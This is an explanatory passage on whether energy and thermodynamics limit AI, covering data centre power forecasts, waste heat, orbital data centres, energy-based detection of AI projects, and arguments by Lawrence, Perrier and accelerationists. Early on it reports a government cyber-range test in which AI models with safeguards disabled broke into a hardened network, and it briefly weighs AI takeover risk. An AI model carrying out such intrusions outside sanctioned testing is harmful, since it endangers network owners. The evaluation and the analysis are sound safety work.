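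Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, $168 would buy 1,680 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 6 × 10^9 joules. This is an upper limit on the run's energy use as long as OpenAI charges at least as much as its electricity costs, since the price also has to pay for chips and buildings. At the lower of Stiefel and Coggan's two figures, 9.7 × 10^14 watts, a superintelligence would use that much energy in about 6 microseconds.

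Using 6 × 10^9 joules over 15.4 hours takes an average of 109 kilowatts. The real figure is probably nearer 10 kilowatts, if chips still cost about ten times as much as the electricity they use. The brain is still much more efficient, since 6 × 10^9 joules would run a 12-watt brain for 16 years. But if a human expert also needed 15.4 hours to break into the network, the model would be at most about 9,000 times less efficient than the expert's brain, whereas the equation gives 27 trillion times.

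The older model, GPT-6 Astra, did the same job for a median of $429. Prices are only a rough guide to energy use, but a 60% drop between two versions of a model is hard to reconcile with the idea that a task takes a fixed amount of computation.

The test was easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. The models faced automated protection but no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than intended. These caveats limit what the test shows about how dangerous the models are in practice, but they don't change the energy figure.

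Training a model takes much more energy than running it once. If training kept a 1-gigawatt data centre busy for a whole year, it would use 3.2 × 10^16 joules, which Stiefel and Coggan's superintelligence would use in 33 seconds. If training instead took 10^29 FLOP on Rubin chips running at 20% of their peak rate, it would use about 3 × 10^17 joules, which the superintelligence would use in between five and six minutes. Developers can run a trained model millions of times, so each use accounts for only a small share of the training energy.

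### Do narrow successes count?

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated such comparisons, writing that success in a limited domain, such as navigating a maze or producing text, does not show human-level intelligence. They accept that programs may be superhuman at chess, but describe it as a highly formal game, very unlike dealing with the physical world. In their view, even building a footpath took more computational ability than any AI system had in 2023.

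Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) repeat the estimate in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*. They say that the largest supercomputer does not yet approximate human intelligence, despite the impressive feats of the best language models. They note that tasks people find easy, such as driving to work, are often the hardest for machines.

The reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Stiefel and Coggan's standard was a machine that could replicate the highest human cognitive abilities, including the ability to adapt. In AISI's test, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier simulated networks. Working out how to break into a network with no planted route is much closer to research than navigating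 a maze.

Hacking is only one domain, and it doesn't require a body. Stiefel and Coggan can fairly say that nobody has built an AI that does everything people do. But their energy argument holds only if some remaining ability, such as building the footpath, takes billions of times more power than these models use. The only reason they give to expect that is the premise that equal intelligence requires equal computation.

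If that premise is part of the definition of intelligence, machines like these do not qualify however well they perform. But the paper also concludes that an AI takeover is highly unlikely any time soon, which does not follow from the definition. An AI that can break into a hardened network using about 100 kilowatts or less can do the same damage whether or not its computation is as complex as a brain's.

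## Electricity supply and waste heat as limits on AI growth

No existing AI needs anything like the power that Stiefel and Coggan calculated in 2023. But AI's total electricity use is growing fast, and power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a shortage of electricity could constrain AI long before chips come near the Landauer limit. People draw three different conclusions from this:

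- Energy will slow the growth of AI.
- Energy will stop it.
- Energy use makes large AI projects visible, and therefore easier to regulate.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### How much power AI uses

Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, an average of 55 gigawatts. That is about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Data centres' total consumption grew by 17% in 2025, while consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

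In September 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, with 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By November a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin in 2028. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record computing capacity has doubled faster, about every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

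Epoch AI estimates that newly added computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The power that new chips need is growing more slowly, at about 1.8-fold a year, because chips are also becoming more energy-efficient.

Efficiency gains have not reduced AI's total energy use. The IEA says that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate it calls unprecedented in the history of energy. But people now use AI for much more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text question.

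### Forecasts to 2030

The most recent major forecast is the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, with AI causing three quarters of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the same forecast in terms of capacity, with about 120 gigawatts of data centres now and another 120 added by the end of the decade. Three quarters of that increase would be about 90 gigawatts for AI.

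The IEA thinks shortages are already holding the industry back. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, and new transmission lines can take several times as long to build as a data centre. In its earlier report, the agency expected electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. Electricity is only part of the reason for the slower growth, since memory chips and advanced chip packaging are also scarce.

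Ostrovsky (2026) is more optimistic in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. He writes that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, nearly as much as all of American industry used on average in 2025. He thinks supply will probably keep up, mainly because electricity is cheap compared with chips. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for power or generate its own. For example, xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days.

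Data centres could also draw more power from the existing grid. Grids have to be large enough for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centres partly shut down at those peaks, giving up 0.25% of their annual consumption, American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts. He adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

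The IEA has doubts about on-site gas. Turbines are in short supply, and because an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half within a second, operators have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they would otherwise need. When the agency checked American projects by satellite, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. It expects on-site gas to provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, far less than the growth in demand.

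Despite their different tones, both forecasts imply that AI's power use will not keep doubling every year until 2030, as it has recently. Five doublings from 30 gigawatts would take it to 960 gigawatts, about a quarter of all the electricity the IEA expects the world to use. Growth in AI's power use will therefore very likely slow, but this does not establish how much AI itself would slow.

### What a power shortage would do to AI progress

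Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss what might hold AI back on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. Most of them work at Google DeepMind. They list seven possible bottlenecks and something that could counter each one:

| Possible bottleneck | What could counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Data generated by AI, simulations, learning by interaction |
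| Demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI, more efficient AI, more infrastructure |
| Large neural networks turn out to be insufficient | Research into new approaches, perhaps with AI's help |
| Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out | AI that chooses better hypotheses and needs fewer experiments |
| AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Large groups of AIs, learning by interaction |
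| Nobody can measure superhuman ability well enough to train for it | AI that helps to design tests and judge results |
| People deliberately slow AI down | Economic pressure and international competition |

Genewein and colleagues do not predict which of these limits will matter, but they say the importance of energy and other resources depends on how AI improves. Their supply could become a major bottleneck if progress comes only from using more computing power, but it might hardly matter if most progress comes from better algorithms.

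They estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, with algorithms contributing about threefold. At that rate it would grow 100,000-fold in five years. If AI's electricity use only triples over those five years, as the IEA projects, while chips keep improving by 40% a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would grow by 3 × 1.4^5 × 3^5, or about 3,900-fold. Developers would then be about a year and a half behind the trend.

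If AI's power supply did not grow, effective compute would still increase about 1,300-fold. This estimate is probably too high, because companies would have to replace their old chips to get the full efficiency gain, and algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had less computing power for experiments. Still, a fixed electricity supply would not stop AI from improving unless chip and software gains also ran out, and the physical limits leave a good deal of room for both.

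The stronger claim appears in the news article *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon* (Amir, 2026), which covers a report by the research firm Gartner. The report suggests that access to power, more than the supply of chips, could be AI's bottleneck by 2030. That may well be true of new data centres in some regions. But a halt in construction would not necessarily halt AI progress, and much of the recent speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from using AI for research, not from building faster.

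### Waste heat and the planet

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that the Earth's capacity to radiate heat will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially.

The argument distinguishes energy sources by whether they add new heat. Solar panels and wind turbines capture energy from the sun that would have turned into heat anyway. Coal, gas and uranium add new heat because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. This is essentially right, although a dark solar panel also adds some heat by absorbing light that pale ground would have reflected.

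Zhu and Zhu then describe the rate at which civilization produces heat as

E_total = E_base − E_opt + E_AI

where E_base is the heat produced by today's economy, E_opt is the heat that AI saves by making the economy more efficient, and E_AI is the heat from AI itself. They think that AI will reduce the total at first. For example, they say that calculating the best routes for the world's 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes waste tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. That much fuel contains roughly 10,000 times as much energy as the calculation would use. Later, they fear, AI could expand until its own heat outweighs the savings and pushes the total past a limit, at which point ecosystems would collapse.

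They want AI development to continue because they think growing complexity is part of the nature of life and a stagnant civilization is vulnerable to threats such as pandemics and asteroid impacts. They recommend using the energy that AI saves for more computing, while keeping total heat at or below its present level.

The paper never gives a value for the limit, so it cannot show how close we are to it. It also says that the Earth's "heat outlet" is already working near its maximum capacity, but the outlet has no maximum. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power an object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Extra heat therefore warms the Earth until the planet radiates that heat away.

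A rough calculation shows how much warming to expect:

1. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates about the same amount.
2. Suppose that people add 1% to this, or 1.2 × 10^15 watts of new heat.
3. Because of the fourth power, the Earth can radiate 1% more by becoming about 0.25% warmer.
4. The average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, and 0.25% of that is about 0.7 kelvin.

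Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, would increase the final figure. The new heat would be a serious problem. The carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere so far traps about 10^15 watts, so the new heat would be like adding that much carbon dioxide again.

It would also take about 1.3 million data centres the size of Colossus 2. AI's capacity at the end of 2025 was a 40,000th of the required power, so it would have to double just over 15 times to reach that level.

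| Doublings after 2025 | AI's power use | Roughly equal to | Date, at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 terawatts | A quarter of the world's electricity | End of 2030 |
| 7 | 3.8 terawatts | All the world's electricity | End of 2032 |
| 9.4 | 20 terawatts | All the energy humanity now uses | 2035 |
| 15.3 | 1,200 terawatts | 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 2041 |

The last date is surprisingly close, a fair warning about what exponential growth could do. But AI would have to use all the world's electricity eight doublings earlier, and IEA forecasts suggest growth will slow well before that. At 25% growth a year, AI would not reach the last row until the 2070s.

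The energy would also have to come from a source that adds heat. At 1,200 terawatts, the world's known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last about a year, so only nuclear power could sustain that rate. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centre companies have conditional deals for 45 gigawatts of small reactors, but 1,200 terawatts is more than 26,000 times as much. Solar power would avoid most of the new heat, though the panels would have to cover an area about the size of Africa.

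As long as data centres burn gas, their carbon dioxide affects the climate much more than their waste heat does. The heat from all of humanity's energy use, about 20 terawatts, equals only about 2% of the heat trapped by the carbon dioxide already in the air. If warming can trigger the sudden ecological collapse that Zhu and Zhu fear, carbon dioxide is likely to do so before waste heat does. The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's total.

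Waste heat therefore limits how much non-solar power people can use on Earth. The limit is far too high to restrain AI over the next decade, and an AI industry anywhere near it would be vastly larger than today's.

### Data centres in orbit

Zhu and Zhu suggest moving data centres into space to keep their heat away from the Earth. Companies have more immediate reasons to move them, since the sun shines almost all the time in a suitable orbit and companies would not have to buy land or wait for a grid connection.

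Space is cold, but as Zhu and Zhu point out, a vacuum is also an excellent insulator. There is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gives off at most

P = 2σAT^4

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvin, and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. At 300 kelvin, each square metre of panel radiates 919 watts. Getting rid of 1 gigawatt takes about 1.1 million square metres, or 1.1 square kilometres. Real panels need to be larger, because they radiate less than a perfect emitter and absorb some heat from the sun and the Earth. Running them hotter helps a lot. At 350 kelvin the area falls to about 0.6 square kilometres.

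The largest project is SpaceX's Starmind, a plan for up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Szondy (2026) reports in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* that each satellite would have 110 square metres of double-sided radiators and use up to 250 kilowatts. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* gives the average as 175 kilowatts. By the formula above, the radiators would have to be at 71°C to handle the average load and 103°C to handle the peak. The average looks achievable, so heat makes orbital data centres big and awkward but not impossible. The peak is about as hot as ordinary chips can safely get, so a satellite could probably sustain it only for short periods.

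The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's Starmind on 25 November 2026. Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026) says that SpaceX must start deployment by November 2033 and have 100,000 satellites in orbit two years later. The licence requires all one million by November 2040. Musk hopes to begin launching in the third quarter of 2027, according to UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only about 17,000 satellites of any kind are in orbit today. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, told the commission that launching the full million could take centuries.

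Other projects are at an earlier stage or much smaller:

- **Google** launched a test satellite in October 2026, and Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, announced later that month that an AI model on board had answered a prompt. The satellite generates only 1 kilowatt, enough to run one of its four chips for about 20 minutes at a time, according to Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip*. Google plans two more satellites in 2027. Google's *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* sets a target of early 2029 for a larger group, each with about the capacity of one data centre rack.
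- **Blue Origin**, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, applied in March 2026 to launch up to 51,600 computing satellites.
- **Starcloud**, a start-up, has raised $250 million. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, writes that its hardest problem will be booking launches after SpaceX retires the Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

At its average load, the full Starmind network would use 175 gigawatts, nearly six times the capacity of all AI data centres at the end of 2025. Even if SpaceX meets every deadline, most of the network's capacity would arrive after 2035, too late to ease a shortage this decade. The economics are also uncertain. Business Today cites an estimate that SpaceX's Starship rocket might have to fly around 1,800 times before orbital data centres could pay for themselves in the 2030s.

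Zhu and Zhu warn that the launches also produce heat, but this is a small problem. A Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane per launch, which releases roughly 5 × 10^13 joules. If it carried 20 satellites, they would keep that much heat off the Earth in about five months. Genewein and colleagues raise more serious concerns. Rocket exhaust could damage the ozone layer, burning up old satellites could alter the upper atmosphere, and crowded orbits could lead to a chain of collisions.

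### Finding AI projects by their energy use

A data centre that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them from company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and sometimes uses drones or thermal cameras. When it doesn't know how many chips a site has, it can estimate the site's power from the visible cooling equipment. At Colossus 2, for instance, Epoch AI (2026) used building plans to predict three more arrays of coolers, which would bring the site's cooling capacity to about 1,390 megawatts. Epoch AI says its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The IEA also uses satellites, and in September 2026 it was tracking 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of about 17 gigawatts.

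If outsiders can do this with mostly public information, governments can surely do it better. They can also act on what they find, because a large data centre usually needs planning permission and a grid connection. People who work on compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it needs, have made similar arguments for years, though they tend to focus more on chips than on electricity.

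Companies that generate their own power are still visible. After xAI installed gas turbines at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide levels had risen sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. But Ostrovsky notes that the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, so the authorities did not necessarily act on what was visible. Moving into orbit would not hide a project either, because Starmind's satellites would be at least 70 metres long and each would need a licence and a rocket.

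Energy use is a much weaker guide to what a data centre is doing. The same building can train a new model, serve millions of users, or do both at once. A regulator couldn't tell from the power bill whether the model is dangerous, and would need inspections or company records to find out.

Small projects are also much harder to detect. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 megawatts are difficult to find, and a company could spread one training run across many of them. It might not need to, because training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP, which would require about 36 megawatts for 100 days on Rubin chips running at 20% of their peak 16-bit rate. Using a finished model takes far less power. The AI that broke into AISI's hardest test network used at most 109 kilowatts on average, about as much as a few dozen electric kettles.

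Energy monitoring is most useful for finding the largest training projects, where the most capable new models are likely to appear first. Any fixed power threshold would become less useful over time. If the energy efficiency of chips keeps improving by 40% a year, a training run that needs 100 megawatts today will need about 26 in four years, even without better software.

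## Comparing self-improving AI to a perpetual motion machine

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, argues that superintelligence may be impossible for the same sort of reason that perpetual motion is. If he is right, no amount of electricity or engineering will produce it. Arguments about power stations and chips are less basic because they depend on numbers that change every year.

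In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*, a blog post from November 2025, Lawrence imagines a 1925 in which every big carmaker is investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel. He wonders whether today's spending on superintelligence is the modern equivalent. He expects AI to transform the world as much as the car did, but calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly" as the promise of perpetual motion.

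In a footnote, he narrows the claim to a "superintelligence singularity", in which AI improvement runs away without limit. This is much easier to argue against than superintelligence in general. An AI could be far more capable than any person and still have limits, so an argument against unlimited intelligence doesn't by itself count against superintelligence.

### Four limits on any learner

Lawrence went furthest in a talk in March 2026. In the slides for Lawrence (2026), *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence violates fundamental physical law. His written notes for the talk, also called *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, describe four things that a self-improving AI has to do, each with a limit:

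- **Learn.** A given set of data can pin down an unknown quantity only so precisely. For example, 10,000 tosses of a roughly fair coin leave any unbiased estimate of its bias uncertain by at least half a percentage point.
- **Remember.** Storing information takes physical space.
- **Compute.** Processing information takes energy.
- **Forget.** Clearing memory for new information releases heat, by Landauer's principle.

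These limits are real, and they apply to people too. None of them shows that AI's abilities must stop near the human level, and by Lawrence's own figures, the energy limit appears to be far above it. He estimates that a year of brain-scale computing at the Landauer limit would take about 100 joules, which a real brain uses in about five seconds. He rightly adds that the 100 joules leave out other energy uses, such as moving data.

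Lawrence also argues that unlimited self-improvement violates conservation of information, because nobody can get more information out of data than the data contain. This limit does apply to facts about the world. For example, an AI with no data on a new virus cannot work out how infectious it is by thinking harder. Waiting for data may well slow self-improvement.

But much of intelligence consists of working out the consequences of what one already knows, which adds no information by Shannon's measure. For example, a multiplication question already determines its answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero gained its skill at chess through computation, by playing against itself with only the rules and no records of human games. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

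### What the inaccessible game contains

Lawrence's formal work is in *The Inaccessible Game* (2025). The "game" is a set of rules, with no players, for how a group of random variables changes over time when nobody outside can observe them.

Three of its four axioms come from earlier work by John Baez, Tobias Fritz and Tom Leinster, who showed that they leave only one way to measure lost information, as a fall in Shannon entropy. The fourth is Lawrence's own. It holds constant the sum of the variables' individual entropies:

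h1 + h2 + … + hn = C

Let H be the joint entropy of all the variables, and let M be the amount of correlation between them, defined as the sum above minus H. Then M + H = C, so correlation can fall only if joint entropy rises by the same amount.

For example, suppose two fair coins always land the same way up. Each has 1 bit of entropy, so C is 2. Together they have only 1 bit, because seeing one coin reveals the other, so H is 1 and M is 1. If the coins become independent, H rises to 2 and M falls to 0, while C stays at 2 because each coin on its own behaves as before.

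Lawrence adds a rule that the system always changes in whatever way raises H fastest without altering C. The resulting equations resemble a framework that physicists use for systems with both reversible motion, like a pendulum's swing, and friction. He argues that the fixed sum corresponds to conserved energy in very large systems that meet certain conditions, and he derives the Landauer limit from this. His test cases are three two-state variables, a simple model of a magnet, and a weight on a spring.

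He acknowledges that he assumes a particular family of probability distributions without proving that the axioms require it, and that part of the mathematical structure holds only in symmetrical cases. The starting point is also a problem, because the game should begin with as much correlation as possible and no joint entropy, but the joint entropy of the coins could never be less than 1 bit. In a second paper, *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (2026), he deals with this by switching to the quantum version of entropy, which can be zero for a whole system even when it is not zero for the parts.

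None of these results is about intelligence, because the game has no tasks or goals and nothing in it corresponds to an AI rewriting its software. The game is also isolated, and its total correlation can only fall, whereas learning creates correlation between a memory and the world. A real AI is not isolated. It can keep learning because it draws power and passes entropy to its surroundings as heat, as a refrigerator does.

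Lawrence has mostly been careful about this comparison. In his January post, *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), he asked whether his line of thought could lead to an impossibility theorem for all-knowing intelligences, answered "I don't know", and called the ideas "only suggestive". His March talk went well beyond that. In his October slides, *Information and Intelligence* (2026), he again posed the comparison with perpetual motion as a question and claimed only to have a framework for studying isolated information.

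He also points out that the link between information and energy matters mostly at microscopic scales. An engine running on information at room temperature would have to use up about 44 exabytes (4.4 × 10^19 bytes) per second to deliver one watt.

### Two attempts at a bound

Other researchers have tried to derive limits that an engineer could calculate. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines the energy efficiency of an intelligent system as

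Φ = P / I

where P is the power it uses and I is its intelligence, measured by a weighted score on a fixed list of tasks. A lower Φ is better. The main bound takes three steps:

1. A system that performs N irreversible bit operations in a time τ uses at least N × kT ln 2 of energy. Real hardware uses F times as much, so P = F × N × kT ln 2 / τ.
2. Perrier assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, so I ≤ αN. The constant α is the "algorithmic yield", or how much intelligence the software gets from each operation.
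3. Dividing P by I gives Φ ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (ατ).

Better software raises α, which lowers the bound. If a new algorithm makes α a thousand times larger, the minimum power for the same intelligence falls by a factor of a thousand. Perrier acknowledges that once hardware is ideal, further gains can come only from α. The derivation sets no upper limit on α, so the inequality is compatible with almost any amount of software improvement.

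The second step is also doubtful. It implies that a machine with no irreversible operations would have no intelligence, but Bennett's reversible computers can do long calculations without erasing anything. Perrier argues that planning is different because it merges possible futures and overwrites memories. Ordinary planners do work that way, but Bennett's method applies to planning programs too. Perrier accepts that it is unclear how far the assumption generalizes.

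Perrier also offers a theorem about systems that change their own structure, which is closer to self-improvement. The theorem is meant to cap the intelligence gained per joule, but the proof doesn't establish this, because it gives a minimum increase in the system's complexity and a cap would require a maximum.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, avoid a single score for intelligence and propose two measures. Epiplexity per joule is the number of bits about the structure of its environment that a system learns for each joule it uses. Empowerment per joule is how many bits of influence its actions have over what it later senses, again for each joule. Their main inequality concerns learning:

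L ≤ Q / (kT ln 2)

where L is the number of bits learned and Q is the heat released. At 300 kelvin, this allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule.

The bound assumes that the system reuses its memory, that the memory's entropy is the same at the end of each cycle as at the start, and that Q includes the heat from preparing blank memory. The last condition is essential because clearing memory releases heat that would otherwise go uncounted. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a machine supplied with blank memory can copy any number of bits onto it while releasing almost no heat, because copying onto a known blank state is reversible.

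They describe these limits as "far beyond current hardware", which a rough calculation supports. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Under the inequality, it could learn all of them while releasing about 5 × 10^-8 joules. Training a recent frontier model at 36 megawatts for 100 days, as estimated earlier, takes 3 × 10^14 joules, roughly 7 × 10^21 times as much. Most of that energy goes into searching for good parameters, which the inequality doesn't cover.

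The number of bits learned is also a poor measure of how useful they are. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives a toy example in which an agent sees two random bits, only one of which determines the right action. An agent that learns the relevant bit always acts correctly, while one that memorizes the other is right half the time. Both store one bit, and the minimum heat each must release is the same.

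### A better algorithm breaks no law

A perpetual motion machine has to deliver work without taking in energy, or turn heat from its surroundings into work with no other effect. An AI that improves its own software draws power throughout and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it does neither. Its improvements increase the number of useful answers it gets from each joule.

Suppose that a program looks up names in an alphabetical list of 14,000, and that each comparison uses a billionth of a joule.

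1. The program starts at the top and checks every name. In the worst case this takes 14,000 comparisons and releases 1.4 × 10^-5 joules of heat.
2. The program rewrites itself to check the middle name first, discard the half that cannot contain the target, and repeat. This takes at most 14 comparisons and releases 1.4 × 10^-8 joules.
3. If each comparison discards 64 bits, the Landauer limit for the new method is about 2.6 × 10^-18 joules, so the program still uses around 5 billion times the minimum.

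The program now does the same job with a thousandth of the operations and a thousandth of the energy. Both versions conserve energy and increase entropy, though the new one increases it by less. On the same power supply, the program can do a thousand searches instead of one. The physics is the same whether a person or the program itself found the better method.

The program cannot repeat this improvement, because no method based on comparisons can guarantee finding a name among 14,000 in fewer than 14 steps. This limit is mathematical, and the program reaches it while still using billions of times the thermodynamic minimum energy.

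Real engines are a better comparison than the fuelless car. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines of the early 1700s converted about 1% of the energy in coal into work, and the best gas power stations are now over 60% efficient. Many of Newcomen's engines pumped water out of coal mines, which helped to produce fuel for more engines. They helped to start an industrial revolution even though thermodynamics limited their efficiency.

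### Where improvement on fixed energy has to stop

An argument close to Lawrence's is sound. With a fixed power supply, an AI that discards information can perform only so many operations per second, and most tasks need some minimum number of operations. At 1 gigawatt and room temperature, the ceiling is 3.5 × 10^29 bit erasures per second. Reversible chips could avoid that ceiling, but they would still have finite speed and memory. Improvement on a fixed power supply must therefore end somewhere, but this argument does not establish where.

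Ruling out infinity settles very little about danger. For runaway growth at a rate of at least a × I^p, the condition described earlier, Jafari and colleagues put the latest time at which capability I would become infinite at

I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

where I(0) is the starting capability. With I(0) = 1, p = 2 and a = 0.1 per year, the answer is 10 years. Now suppose that physics stops growth at a trillion times the starting level, which is the room that a cautious reading of Forethought's estimate leaves even if energy use never grows. A curve growing at exactly this rate would hit that ceiling about 0.3 milliseconds before the 10 years were up. No real AI would follow the curve that far, because experiments and chip factories take time. But those practical delays would be doing the work, and the second law would have almost no effect on the outcome.

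Jafari and colleagues also propose a way to check which kind of growth is happening. If a 1% gain in capability consistently raises the speed of improvement by more than 1%, capability can grow toward infinity in a finite time unless something else stops it. If the gain raises the speed by 1% or less, growth can still be very fast, but capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. Nobody yet has a good enough scale for capability to measure this.

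### Does the second law favour acceleration?

Effective accelerationists, often called e/acc, also argue from thermodynamics but draw the opposite conclusion. Their founding essay, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in 2022 under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the thermodynamic-chip company Extropic.

The essay presents the movement as following the "will of the universe". It argues that physics makes a future far more likely if its matter has organized itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. Intelligent civilizations are good at this, so the universe favours more intelligence and more energy use. On this view, trying to slow AI is both futile and a mistake.

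The physics comes from Jeremy England, who developed a theory called dissipative adaptation while at MIT. It describes a clump of particles that an outside force keeps shaking. If the clump happens to take a shape that absorbs energy well, it may gain enough energy to cross a barrier into a new shape. It then loses that energy as heat and cannot easily go back. Over time, the clump can come to look adapted to the shaking. Djordjevic accepts this as an account of how some systems organize themselves, but points out that hurricanes and flames also build or maintain order without being intelligent.

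England's result is too narrow to support the essay's argument. In a 2015 paper, he showed that the relative odds of two outcomes depend on their energies, how easy each is to reach, and the work absorbed along the way. Absorbed work determines which is more likely only if the other two factors are about equal for both outcomes. The result also concerns how a system reached its present state, so it doesn't imply that the system will dissipate more in future.

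No established law requires nature to maximize entropy production. The second law forbids total entropy from falling but does not set how fast it rises. Coal, for example, lay underground for 300 million years although it could have burned in the air above. Some physicists have proposed a principle of maximum entropy production. Lawrence builds it into his game, but his notes acknowledge that it is disputed. In 1975 Landauer showed that which of two states a driven system is more likely to be in can depend on conditions along the path between them, so the entropy produced in each state is not enough to predict the result.

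Even if nature did favour entropy, intelligence would contribute little. Sunlight turns into heat whether it lands on a solar panel or on bare rock, and the lifeless Moon absorbs a larger share of its sunlight than the Earth does. A smarter program can also produce less entropy for the same job, as the name search did. Accelerationists could reply that efficiency leads people to use more energy overall, which fits AI's recent growth. But this is an economic pattern, and it has exceptions. Energy use per person in the United States has fallen by about a fifth since the 1970s, while the country has become much richer.

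A physical tendency is not a reason to act, either. Gravity pulls everything downwards, but that doesn't make building bridges futile or wrong. Nobody would need to campaign for acceleration if it were unstoppable, and if people can slow it down, whether they should depends on what they value. Entropy is a poor guide to that decision, since an AI that killed everyone and covered the planet in data centres could produce plenty of it. The founding essay says that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life, so its supporters may not see this as an objection, though most other people would.

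Accelerationists have better arguments that don't depend on thermodynamics. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which also praised Jezos, that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. People can test this claim about benefits and risks against evidence.

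## Growing prediction errors as a limit on what AI can foresee

Even an AI with unlimited energy and computing power would have only imperfect measurements of the world. The LessWrong post *Why entropy means you might not have to worry as much about superintelligent AI* predicts superintelligence within a decade, but argues that errors in such an AI's predictions will build up until the predictions are no better than noise. It concludes that a rival with far less computing power could then win by luck, so no single AI would stay dominant for long.

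The post combines several claims of very different quality into one argument from entropy. One is that disorder tends to increase in any system, including an AI. The second law implies this only for isolated systems, and an AI with a power supply is not isolated.

Computers can finish a ten-day weather forecast in minutes because useful forecasts leave out nearly all atomic detail. The claim that no AI could simulate an open system faster than the system itself runs is probably true of simulations that include every atom, but not of forecasts like these. Open systems are hard to predict mainly because of unmeasured outside influences, and faster computing doesn't supply those measurements.

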